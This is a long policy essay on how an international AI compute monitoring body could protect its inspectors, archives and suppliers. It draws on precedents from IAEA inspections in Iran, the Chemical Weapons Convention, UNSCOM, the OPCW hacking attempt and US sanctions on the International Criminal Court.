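Iran has used both lawful and disputed methods against IAEA inspectors. On 28 October 2019, guards turned away an inspector at the entrance to the Natanz enrichment plant after an explosives detector went off. Iran briefly stopped her from leaving the country and withdrew her designation. It said the alarm had gone off repeatedly and suggested she might have carried a suspicious substance. The IAEA disputed Iran's account and called her detention unacceptable.

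Iran was entitled to withdraw the inspector's designation, and a plant may screen visitors for explosives. Stopping her from leaving is much harder to defend, because the immunities agreement forbids detention so that a host can't settle such a suspicion by force. Iran could have reported its evidence to the IAEA and asked it to waive her immunity.

In September 2023, Iran withdrew the designations of several more inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran's foreign ministry called the step retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, and did not accuse the inspectors of wrongdoing.

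The loss was larger than the number of inspectors suggests. In a statement on the day of the decision, the IAEA (2023) said they had unique knowledge of enrichment technology and had done essential work at the enrichment plants. VOA reported that the agency conceded Iran was allowed to reject inspectors but called the way it had done so unprecedented and harmful. An AI body could be even more vulnerable to this tactic, because at first it might have only a handful of people who could tell from a data centre's records what had been trained there.

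### Iran since 2025

On 14 May 2025, two IAEA inspectors at Iran's underground Fordow plant kept some pages of a design document that should have stayed in the agency's office there, and took them to Vienna. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and said it regretted the mistake. In August, Iran objected to both inspectors' continued designation because they had breached the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the objection unjustified, since the pages described part of the interior but contained nothing that endangered the plant's security. Iran had a real complaint, but the loss of two experienced inspectors was out of proportion to the mistake. An inspector at an AI site could make a similar mistake by leaving a configuration file on a laptop.

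Inspections in Iran had largely stopped before the country suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA halted its work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that 221 of the 223 lawmakers present had voted for it. According to Iran International, the law said cooperation could resume only if Iran's demands were met, including security for its nuclear sites and scientists.

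In August, Iran proposed to consider inspections of undamaged facilities case by case, and to negotiate about the damaged ones after sending a report on them. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding more information. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

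Iran's safety argument is stronger for the bombed sites than for the others. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 declared nuclear facilities, 13 of them unaffected by the attacks of June 2025. Three of those 13 are at the Bushehr power plant, the only place inspectors had visited in the months before the report. Fighting in 2026 had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, yet Iran still let inspectors in that June, so it could apparently arrange a visit under threat when it wanted to.

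The latest exchange, in November 2026, changed little. Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and said nobody must misuse what the IAEA learned. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said inspectors had long been ready to return. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

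The IAEA therefore still cannot say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent are, although its guidelines call for a check every month. Iran did not need to arrest anyone to keep inspectors out, so better immunities would not have helped. The agency has been monitoring the sites with satellite images, which show damage and traffic. Such images would be less useful for AI. A monitoring body could use them to find a large data centre and perhaps estimate its power use, but not to distinguish a banned training run from ordinary commercial work.

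### American conditions on chemical inspections

The United States has limited inspections by passing laws in advance. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Congress put several limits on inspectors into an implementing law in 1998.

The owner of an American plant may refuse to let inspectors in, and the government must then get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough, and the judge mainly checks that the plant falls under the convention and that the inspection follows its rules. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, with evidence that establishes probable cause. These requirements uphold the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and the convention allows states to take such constitutional duties into account when they give access for a challenge inspection.

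The warrant rule is defensible, but it could complicate AI inspections. Most large American data centres belong to companies. The state that requests an inspection may have learned about a suspected breach from a spy or an intercepted message, and it might not want to give that evidence to an American judge. The MIRI draft also allows only 24 hours to open the site. Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of a licence to run a large cluster, so that the government would seldom need a warrant.

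The 1998 law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such general exception, and states are supposed to protect secrets through managed access. No president is known to have used the power, and no state has requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so the power has not been seriously tested. The United States took a similar position in 1967, when it offered to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, except those with direct national security significance.

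Such an exception could cover the most important AI sites. A company may train models for the public and for the armed forces on the same chips, so a president could plausibly claim that an inspection of its main data centre threatened national security. Other states could then give themselves the same power.

The third American limit is a ban on sending chemical samples from the United States to a laboratory abroad. It keeps foreign competitors from analysing companies' formulas. But the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors transfer samples when they consider it necessary, and the Director-General chooses the laboratories. If every sample has to stay in the country under suspicion, other governments have less reason to believe a negative result.

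The equivalent for AI would be a ban on taking training code, data or detailed logs out of the country. A rerun facility in Vienna or Geneva could then not rerun any American training. Before paying for a central facility, negotiators should find out whether Congress would insist on such a ban. If it would, the body might have to put a secure facility in each of the main inspected states and send only its conclusions to headquarters.

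### Can immunity shelter spies?

Governments have good reason to worry about espionage by inspectors. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Iraq had lost a war and had to accept the inspectors the commission chose. Many were on loan from governments that still paid their salaries, and the commission relied heavily on Western intelligence.

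From 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units they believed were hiding weapons, which was arguably part of the commission's job. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's system of remote cameras, apparently without the commission's knowledge, and had collected Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, also accused Washington of using the commission for its own spying. American officials acknowledged helping the commission gather intelligence, but denied using the commission to undermine the Iraqi government.

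Iraq had complained of spying for years, often to obstruct legitimate inspections. The reports showed that it had been at least partly right. The commission's inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body. The commission had made some valuable findings and destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons, but states that remember the affair will not accept an inspector's immunity on trust.

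The new body hired its inspectors as UN employees, who had to promise not to take instructions from any government. IAEA staff have the same duty. This rule removes the open conflict of interest when a defence ministry pays an inspector, but it won't stop an inspector who secretly works for one. It also couldn't cover the American and Chinese representatives in the MIRI draft, whose job is to serve their governments.

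Mixing nationalities on a team helps a little more, because an inspector can less easily wander off or photograph something irrelevant without a colleague noticing. But the commission's teams were already mixed, and a hidden antenna could work without any team member misbehaving.

Rules on approved equipment deal with that problem more directly. If Iraq had been able to examine the cameras, as states can under the chemical weapons annex, it might have found the extra electronics. An AI body could go further by bringing two copies of each device and letting the inspected state choose one to take apart. If only one copy contained a bug, the state would have an even chance of picking it. After five such visits, the chance that the state had picked the clean copy every time would be about 3 per cent. The state would still have to recognise the bug, and a change inside a chip could be very hard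 to find.

The right to reject inspectors lets a state exclude people it suspects without proving its case. Iraq had no such right. In November 1997 it ordered all the American inspectors out, and the commission withdrew most of the others in protest. The right might have made that confrontation less likely, but Iraq would probably have used it against the most effective inspectors, as Iran later did. An annual limit on rejections would let a state exclude a suspected spy but not remove a third of the experts.

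Waiving an inspector's immunity comes too late to prevent the damage from spying. The IAEA must waive immunity in some cases, but under the chemical weapons annex the Director-General only "may" do so. A spy would probably have left the country before either organisation decided, and a trial would not recover the stolen information. If the IAEA denies that an inspector has abused immunity, the state can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, which both sides must accept. Even if the state wins, it may withhold only the privilege that the inspector abused, and it must not stop the agency's main work.

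## Who could read the information it collects?

An AI monitoring body would bring together information that companies and governments now keep from one another. The law would forbid its host country and its members to search its archive. But it wouldn't stop a hacker or a dishonest employee, and it would do little to protect copies the body had already given to governments. The risk of exposure therefore depends heavily on what the body collects and where it keeps it.

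### What would be in the archive

Under the MIRI draft, each state would send the CTB a register of its large chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and details of the links between them. Before a monitored training run, the state would have to show CTB staff the code and data. During the run, the staff could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance. Several would add to the archive, such as interviews with developers, customs records and banks' reports of large chip purchases.

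| What the body might hold | Why someone would want it |
| --- | --- |
| Chip register | An enemy could use it as a list of targets, and a smuggler could look for poorly guarded chips |
| Training code and data | A rival company could copy methods that took months of experiments; the data may include personal or military information |
| Checkpoints and finished models | A thief could run the model at once and strip out its safeguards |
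| Power and network measurements | Competitors could see when a company starts a large training run and roughly how large it is |
| Interview notes | An employer could find out who criticised it, and a foreign spy service could find out who is unhappy at work |
| Whistleblowers' names | A government could arrest them or threaten their families |
| Codes for switching off chips | An attacker could shut down data centres |

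The fear that the register could serve as a target list is reasonable. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips into declared sites is that other states could disable the chips more easily if a government broke the treaty.

Models are unusually easy to steal. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. A thief needs only some rented chips to run it, whereas someone who steals the design of a centrifuge still has to build a factory.

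The draft allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely using switch-off codes. These codes would be useless as evidence and very dangerous in the wrong hands, so the body should keep them well away from its inspection files.

Whistleblowers can be hard to protect even if nobody writes down their names. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, and point to an American programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. A payment that large would leave bank records that could identify the whistleblower. They also suggest interviewing employees regularly, since an employer might stop a whistleblower from contacting the body. If inspectors interview everyone, being interviewed doesn't suggest that someone is a whistleblower. But the MIRI draft lets a researcher's home state oversee such interviews, so that state's officials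 could hear the answers before the notes were archived.

### What inviolability covers

The best-known rule on archives is in the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which makes an embassy's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", as quoted in the legal database CaseMine. The UN's immunities convention has a similar rule for all documents the UN owns or holds, wherever they are. Such a rule would protect an inspector's files outside headquarters in any state that had accepted it.

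These texts were written with paper files in mind, but they almost certainly cover digital files too, because an official who copies a hard drive does the same harm as one who empties a filing cabinet. A new agreement should still name databases, backups and encryption keys, to avoid a court dispute over whether they are covered. Messages in transit have legal protection in the host state and in member states that have promised it. Any other state can tap a cable on its own territory without breaking a commitment to the body, so in practice the body has to rely on encryption.

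The British case *Bancoult (No 3)* shows what happens to this protection after a leak. Britain removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, between 1971 and 1973, and in April 2010 it decided to create a marine reserve there and ban fishing. Olivier Bancoult, who chaired a group of Chagossian refugees, argued that the real aim was to keep them from returning. His main evidence was a May 2009 cable in which the American embassy in London apparently reported a conversation with British officials about the plan. Chelsea Manning had leaked the cable, according to the American Society of International Law, and newspapers had published it. A lower court would not let Bancoult rely on it as genuine, because embassy archives are inviolable.

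In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), all seven judges held that the lower court should have admitted the leaked US cable. They accepted that a court in the host country normally can't use documents from an embassy's archive, even if someone else stole them, because a court is part of the state. But this cable had probably leaked from Washington or another office that received it, where the copy belonged to the US government rather than to the embassy's archive. It had also spread so widely that it was no longer confidential. Bancoult still lost, because five judges thought the cable would not have changed the finding about the UK government's motive.

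The ruling concerned an embassy, and courts elsewhere might decide differently about an international organisation. If they followed it, though, shareholders or a regulator could use the body's file on a training run as evidence against the company once a hacker had published it. The company would have given the body access on the understanding that the file would stay secret. Lord Mance noted that Bancoult had no responsibility for the publication, so a court might be less willing to admit the file if the claimant had arranged the leak.

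The reasoning about copies matters even more because, under the MIRI draft, the CTB would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China. By the judges' logic, any copy in Washington would be an American government document, and only American rules would govern who else could read it. The body could reduce the problem by attaching written conditions to each file. Lord Sumption thought a document could stay within an embassy's archive after the embassy passed it to another part of its government, if the terms kept it under the embassy's control. Lady Hale thought confidentiality markings could help.

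### Files held by a cloud supplier

Under Lord Sumption's test of control, the body can argue that files on rented servers are still under its control if the contract lets the supplier store them but not read or share them. The supplier's home government may disagree. Since 2018, American law has required cloud companies that receive a valid warrant to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. The 1945 law on international organisations' immunities makes their archives inviolable, but only if the United States takes part in the organisation and the president has recognised it. Even then, the body could object only if it knew about the warrant, and a judge can order the supplier to keep it secret.

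A better safeguard is to encrypt files before they leave the building and keep the keys inside. The supplier could then hand over only unreadable data, though it could still cut off the service. Encryption works for storage but not for rerunning a training computation, because chips normally need readable data. Scher and Thiergart discuss a partial solution, a sealed area within a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. They warn that existing chips may not keep out a well-funded government.

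### What staff may read and repeat

Inviolability restrains governments, so an inspectorate needs other rules to restrain its own staff. The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, has the most detailed ones. They are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* and a long policy that puts the annex into practice.

The policy, OPCW (2017), classifies confidential information as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected", depending on how much harm a leak would do. The government that supplies the information chooses the level, and nobody may lower it without that government's written consent. If the government reveals sensitive information without choosing a level, inspectors must treat the information as highly protected. A government may not use secrecy to hide a breach of the convention.

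Each job description at the OPCW states which confidential information the post requires, and seniority alone does not entitle anyone to read a file. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to files about its territory. The organisation records who opened a file and when. An employee normally needs a senior colleague's recorded consent to copy a highly protected document, and each copy is numbered. As far as possible, files identify a plant by a code instead of its name. An AI body could adopt most of these rules, but the codes would be less useful. Few data centres draw 300 megawatts, so anyone who saw that figure in a file could probably guess which data centre it described.

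Staff must keep what they learn secret even after they leave. They also sign individual secrecy agreements, which cover their employment and the five years after it. The Director-General must discipline anyone who breaks the rules, and in serious cases may waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A trial is possible only if the leak is a crime in a country that has jurisdiction over it. If a Brazilian employee in Vienna sold a Chinese company's training code to a buyer in Dubai, it might be unclear which country could prosecute. An AI treaty should require every member to make such leaks a crime, wherever its nationals commit them.

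The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its employees. A commission considers disputes between a government and the organisation, but a company whose formula is leaked has no claim against the OPCW. Chemical companies have apparently tolerated this, partly because inspectors seldom need to take the most valuable information away. A company would be much less willing to accept it if its main asset were a model that the monitoring body had copied.

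The system is weaker where it shares files with many governments. The OPCW must routinely give its members the data they need to be confident that others comply, including each state's annual declarations. Each government must protect this data about as well as its own comparable secrets, and explain on request how it does so. But the access log in The Hague can't record who opens the files in 193 capitals. An AI body could avoid some of this exposure by giving most members only its conclusions, but those members would then have to trust its analysts.

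The IAEA's rules are less elaborate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, tells companies that the IAEA's Statute bars inspectors from disclosing industrial secrets. The IAEA's protocol with Slovenia, which the legal database Tax-Fin-Lex reproduces, commits it to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and technological secrets. The IAEA also updated its secrecy rules when such protocols began to widen inspectors' access in the late 1990s, according to a statement that the Acronym Institute published.

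The IAEA also limits the damage from leaks by collecting less. Under the older safeguards rules reprinted in IAEA (2026), it may request only the minimum amount of design information. The state has detailed records kept in the country for at least two years, inspectors audit them there, and the agency receives periodic reports based on them. A US rule published by FindLaw also requires a nuclear company to show IAEA representatives relevant classified information, but only after the American nuclear regulator has authorised it in writing.

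The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran usually reach journalists within hours of going to member governments. The leaks seem to come mostly from those governments, and the agency can't discipline their diplomats.

### The car park in The Hague

The OPCW's members approved the latest changes to its confidentiality policy on 30 November 2017. Less than five months later, Russian military intelligence tried to get into the organisation's network from outside its building.

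Four Russian officers landed in Amsterdam on 10 April 2018, and an official from the Russian embassy met them at the airport. They parked a hired car at the hotel next to the OPCW. In the boot were a computer, a battery and an antenna hidden under a coat, which could intercept wireless traffic and collect employees' passwords. Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped them on 13 April. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England and on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The officers also had train tickets to Switzerland and had looked up the OPCW's partner laboratory at Spiez. Russia denied that they were spies and called the trip routine.

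The Netherlands had kept its promises and the archive was still legally inviolable, but this did not deter four men with an antenna. Russia had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it also had to respect the organisation's immunities, but that obligation did not deter it either.

The operation also exposed a limit of access logs. The confidentiality policy requires a log-in procedure that stops one person from using another's name, but a spy with a stolen password could still log in as a staff member, and the log would record the activity as that person's. The wireless network probably did not lead to the most sensitive files, because the OPCW keeps those on a separate classified network. An AI body would need the same separation, and it should require a physical key as well as a password. It would also need the host's police and intelligence services to watch the car park, because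 only they can do that properly.

### Data embassies and humanitarian data

A data embassy is a server room abroad with legal protection similar to an embassy's. Estonia has one in a Luxembourg government data centre, where it keeps backups of important registers, such as those for land and population. Cyberattacks had disrupted Estonian banks, ministries and newspapers in 2007, and the government also worried about losing its records if Russia ever occupied the country. Under a June 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, the Estonian part of the premises is inviolable, and Luxembourg's officials may not search the servers. The two governments wrote this protection into the agreement instead of relying on the Vienna Convention because a room full of servers isn't a diplomatic mission in the usual sense.

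A monitoring body could use the same arrangement to keep a second copy of its archive outside its host country. If the host then seized its servers or cut their power, the body could keep working from the copy. But it would have two sites to guard, and a thief could choose the weaker one. Because Luxembourg is in the EU and NATO, China might prefer a different location.

Legal protection does little to stop hackers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is based in Geneva under an agreement that makes its archives inviolable, but in January 2022 it discovered that intruders had reached data on more than 515,000 people, many of them missing or separated from their families by war. At least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had collected the data, and a contractor in Switzerland hosted the servers. The intruders had entered through a flaw that the ICRC had not yet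 patched, and had been inside for 70 days.

The ICRC has since opened a delegation for cyberspace in Luxembourg, where it has been granted immunities and can test secure systems. It is also developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable version of the red cross that would mark a server as off limits to military hackers under the law of war. In October 2024 an international conference that included the parties to the Geneva Conventions encouraged the work. The emblem would not suit an AI body, which has no claim to that humanitarian protection, and it could help a spy find the right server. The ICRC's experience with patching and contractors is more useful to an AI body than the emblem.

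### Where to keep one training record

The effect of different storage arrangements is easiest to see with an example. Suppose a company uses 1,000 H100 chips to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The declared training run is just under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations. At 40 per cent of the chips' full speed, it should take about 24 days. The record contains the company's declaration, a power log from the body's own meter, and the code, data and checkpoints. But the company lied about the run, which actually used 4 trillion tokens, took 49 days and broke the limit.

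However the record is stored, the body should compute a digital fingerprint of each part as soon as that part exists, and send the fingerprint to all parties. If anyone later changes even one digit of the record, the fingerprint will no longer match. The parties can't use the fingerprint to check whether the original declaration was true.

**Central storage.** The body copies the whole record to its seat. Its analysts can compare the declaration with the power log, rerun part of the training and return to the record years later if a new suspicion arises. The inspected state can't take the record back. However, a single break-in could expose the code and models of every company the body inspects. The MIRI draft would also have the body share information about declared runs with the United States and China. If that included the code, each country would get the other's training methods.

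**Local analysis.** The code, data and checkpoints stay in a sealed room in the inspected state. Inspectors analyse them there, on machines both sides have examined, and send only a short result to the body's seat, such as the amount of computation used and whether it was within the limit. Anyone who stole information from the seat would therefore get little of value. But the inspected state controls the building, so it could tamper with the machines or keep the inspectors out.

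A country that holds a monitoring body's recordings can refuse to hand them over. From February 2021, Iran kept the recordings from some IAEA cameras in the country and said it would release them only if the United States lifted sanctions. The IAEA never got them. That June, an attack on a workshop at Karaj damaged several of the cameras, and when the agency later examined them, the memory unit of one was missing. The agency could not fully reconstruct what Iran had produced in those years.

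With **split storage**, the body encrypts the record, keeps copies in several countries and divides the key among several holders. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one other point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but any two points fix the line and give the key. Using a curve that takes three points to fix would require three holders.

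If any k of n holders can open a file, any n − k + 1 of them can keep it shut. Suppose the body, the United States, China, Switzerland and Brazil each hold a share, and three must agree. China alone could not block an investigation of a Chinese company, but it would have to accept that three others could open the file without it. If the rule required both American and Chinese consent, either country could block access to evidence of its own breach.

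| | Who could read the record | Who could alter it | Who could withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central storage | Authorised staff, a successful hacker and, for whatever the body shared with them, both powers | A dishonest administrator, though the fingerprint would expose the change | The body's managers, or a host that broke its promises |
| Local analysis | The company, inspectors on site and probably the inspected government | The inspected state, if it tampered with the machines before inspectors took the fingerprint | The inspected state |
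| Split storage, three of five keys | Any three key holders together | Whoever handled it before encryption; later changes would show | Any three key holders together |

The body could keep different kinds of information in different places. The declaration and the power log are small and would do limited harm if they leaked, so they could go to the body's seat. The code, data and checkpoints could stay in the inspected state. Whistleblowers' names need to be split into parts that are stored separately, with no part held by the government they reported on, and the working files should use numbers in place of names. Under the MIRI draft, both powers receive information about declared runs. Negotiators would also have to make clear that this information excludes the code, data and checkpoints.

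Under that arrangement, the analysts at the seat would see a declared run of 24 days and a power log showing 49 days of heavy use. The company could reply that its chips spent the other 25 days answering customers' questions. Inspectors would then have to open the sealed room and compare that claim with the checkpoints. If the government refused them entry, the body would still have the log and could report both the discrepancy and the refusal.

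## What if the host or another power applies pressure?

An AI monitoring body under pressure might win its legal case too late for the ruling to help. In past disputes, organisations kept working mainly because they could meet elsewhere or had prepared in advance.

### The attempt to close the PLO's mission

In 1974 the UN General Assembly made the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) an observer, and the PLO kept a mission in New York so that its delegates could attend meetings. In December 1987 President Reagan signed the Anti-Terrorism Act, even though the State Department had advised that the 1947 headquarters agreement obliged the United States to let the mission's staff into the country. The Act made it illegal from 21 March 1988 to run an office in the United States on the PLO's behalf or with its money.

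The 1947 UN headquarters agreement with the United States sends disputes to three arbitrators. On 14 January 1988, UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar invoked that procedure over a US law aimed at closing the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission in New York. The United States replied that it hadn't yet decided how to apply the law. In March it said that it would close the mission and that arbitration would serve no useful purpose. It never named its arbitrator, and the agreement, like the IAEA's with Austria, has no provision for a party that fails to do so.

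On 2 March the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which is not normally binding, on whether the United States had to arbitrate. The judges answered unanimously 55 days later that it did, and that a country can't use its own laws to escape a treaty. The United States still didn't appoint an arbitrator.

The Justice Department sued to close the mission, but on 29 June an American judge, Edmund Palmieri, ruled that the Act didn't apply to it, because Congress hadn't clearly said it meant to override the headquarters agreement. The government decided not to appeal, and the mission stayed open.

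That ruling had force because the government obeyed its own courts, but it depended on the wording of one statute. Congress could have passed a clearer statute, and American courts would probably have applied it despite the treaty. A monitoring body would be safer in a country whose constitution ranks treaties above ordinary laws, as the Dutch constitution does for treaty provisions that bind everyone.

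### Refused visas

In November 1988 Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, applied for a visa to address the General Assembly. Secretary of State George Shultz refused on 26 November, citing the PLO's links to terrorism and a security reservation that Congress had attached to the headquarters agreement. The UN's legal counsel replied that the agreement did not allow the refusal. On 2 December the Assembly voted 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva, and Arafat spoke there on 13 December. The UN could move the debate so quickly because it already had a hall and interpreters in Geneva.

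The United States did something similar on 29 August 2025, when it denied or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials shortly before the Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. The decision affected the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 others, but the State Department exempted the permanent mission's staff. This time the Assembly stayed in New York. On 19 September it voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, and he did so six days later. Video was far cheaper than moving the debate, but Abbas missed the private meetings where leaders do much of their bargaining.

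Neither refusal led to arbitration. In 2019 the Assembly had recommended that the Secretary-General seriously consider arbitration over other visa problems, which mostly affected Iranian and Russian delegates, but no case seems to have followed. The UN depends on the United States in many other ways and may expect to lose more from a formal dispute than it would gain from a few visas.

In 2026 the members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains that the United States had sanctioned some of the court's elected officials and that visa restrictions affected some delegations and NGOs. The members' bureau decided on the move on 28 September, two months before the meeting, and said the change set no precedent.

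### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The United States hasn't joined it. According to Marc Weller's *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the United States argues that no international court should try its nationals without its consent. But the court's founding treaty covers crimes on a member's territory, whoever commits them, so American soldiers abroad could face charges.

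An AI body could face the same problem. If the United States left the treaty and Malaysia stayed in, inspectors might still want to visit an American company's data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia could lawfully let them in, but the United States might object as strongly as it does to the court.

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the International Criminal Court (ICC) investigate Americans or citizens of allies such as Israel, whose prime minister the court wants to arrest. The sanctions freeze a person's American assets and forbid Americans to provide services to them. The government sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, that month, then four judges in June, two judges and two deputy prosecutors in August, and two more judges in December. On 18 August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye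 Seye, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). It had by then sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, according to Duval's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (2026).

The effects on these people went beyond their American property. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that British banks had blocked his accounts. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, later described losing accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. Expedia also cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

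On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." According to the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions (*October 9, 2026*, 2026), the listing blocks any of the court's property that is in the United States or held by Americans. It also cuts the court off from dollars, financial services and American technology companies, though American businesses have six months to end their dealings with it (Quell, *‘Piece by piece’*, 2026).

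The delay comes from licences, which are temporary or limited exemptions. Mr. Sanctions lists four, including one for telecommunications and business software and another for pensions. But James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), warns that the United States can withdraw them at any time and that companies will already be looking for ways to leave.

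### Why the headquarters agreement doesn't help

The Netherlands doesn't seem to have broken its headquarters agreement with the court. But the United States isn't a party to that agreement, and it doesn't bind companies such as Microsoft, or even Dutch banks. Unless Dutch law says otherwise, a Dutch bank may be free to drop a customer that has become too risky.

American sanctions reach European companies in two ways. When a bank in Amsterdam sends dollars to a bank in Nairobi, the money usually passes through a bank in New York, which must block the payment if it involves a listed organisation. The United States can also sanction a foreign company for helping a listed organisation, which is known as a secondary sanction. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) names banks, insurers and technology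 companies among those at risk, and adds that NGOs have become afraid to send the court evidence.

Sexton cites a court official's estimate that, at the start of 2025, over 90 per cent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies, which the United States could put pressure on.

An AI monitoring body would have an advantage over the court if the United States joined its treaty, because the treaty could forbid every party to sanction the body, its staff or its suppliers. It could also keep that ban in force for two years after a party withdrew, so that a government couldn't withdraw and immediately freeze the body's accounts. A determined government might break this promise too, but the body and its suppliers would at least have a treaty to cite in that country's courts.

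The same clause should bind China. In March 2021 China sanctioned several members of the European Parliament and a Berlin research institute, barring them from the country and from doing business with it. A company that makes server parts in China might not want to supply a monitoring body that China had sanctioned.

### What the Netherlands and the EU did

The Dutch government has defended the International Criminal Court in public and worked on its payments in private. *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC* (Darroch, 2026) reports that foreign minister Tom Berendsen told the court's members that the Netherlands wanted to reverse the US sanctions and prevent new ones. But Berendsen also called it "challenging" to keep international payments flowing, The Hague Insider reported in November in *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms*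 (2026). Sexton suggests that the government guarantee protection for Dutch companies that keep serving the court.

The EU's strongest legal tool is its 1996 Blocking Statute, which forbids people and companies in the EU from complying with foreign sanctions listed in its annex. *Defending Justice* (2025), by the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq, argued early on that the EU should add Trump's order to that annex. The United States later sanctioned Al-Haq too. The European Commission can add the order without a positive vote by the member states or the European Parliament, and companies that lose business can then claim damages, as Duval explains.

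However, the statute has a poor record. The Commission extended it in 2018 to cover renewed American sanctions on Iran, but Total and other large European companies left Iran anyway. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, gave notice to end an Iranian bank's telephone and internet contracts in Hamburg. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer can challenge such a termination, and that the company must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests it was obeying the sanctions. But judges must also consider the losses the company would suffer by keeping the customer. The bank waited three years for this partial answer, and an AI body could hardly wait that long to secure its data lines.

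Duval thinks the statute could work better this time, because a company that sells electricity or meals in The Hague has much less to lose in the United States than a bank does. Sexton expects most companies to pay an EU fine rather than risk their access to American finance. They may both be right about different suppliers. The statute could help keep electricity and meals supplied, but a bank that needs dollars would probably still leave.

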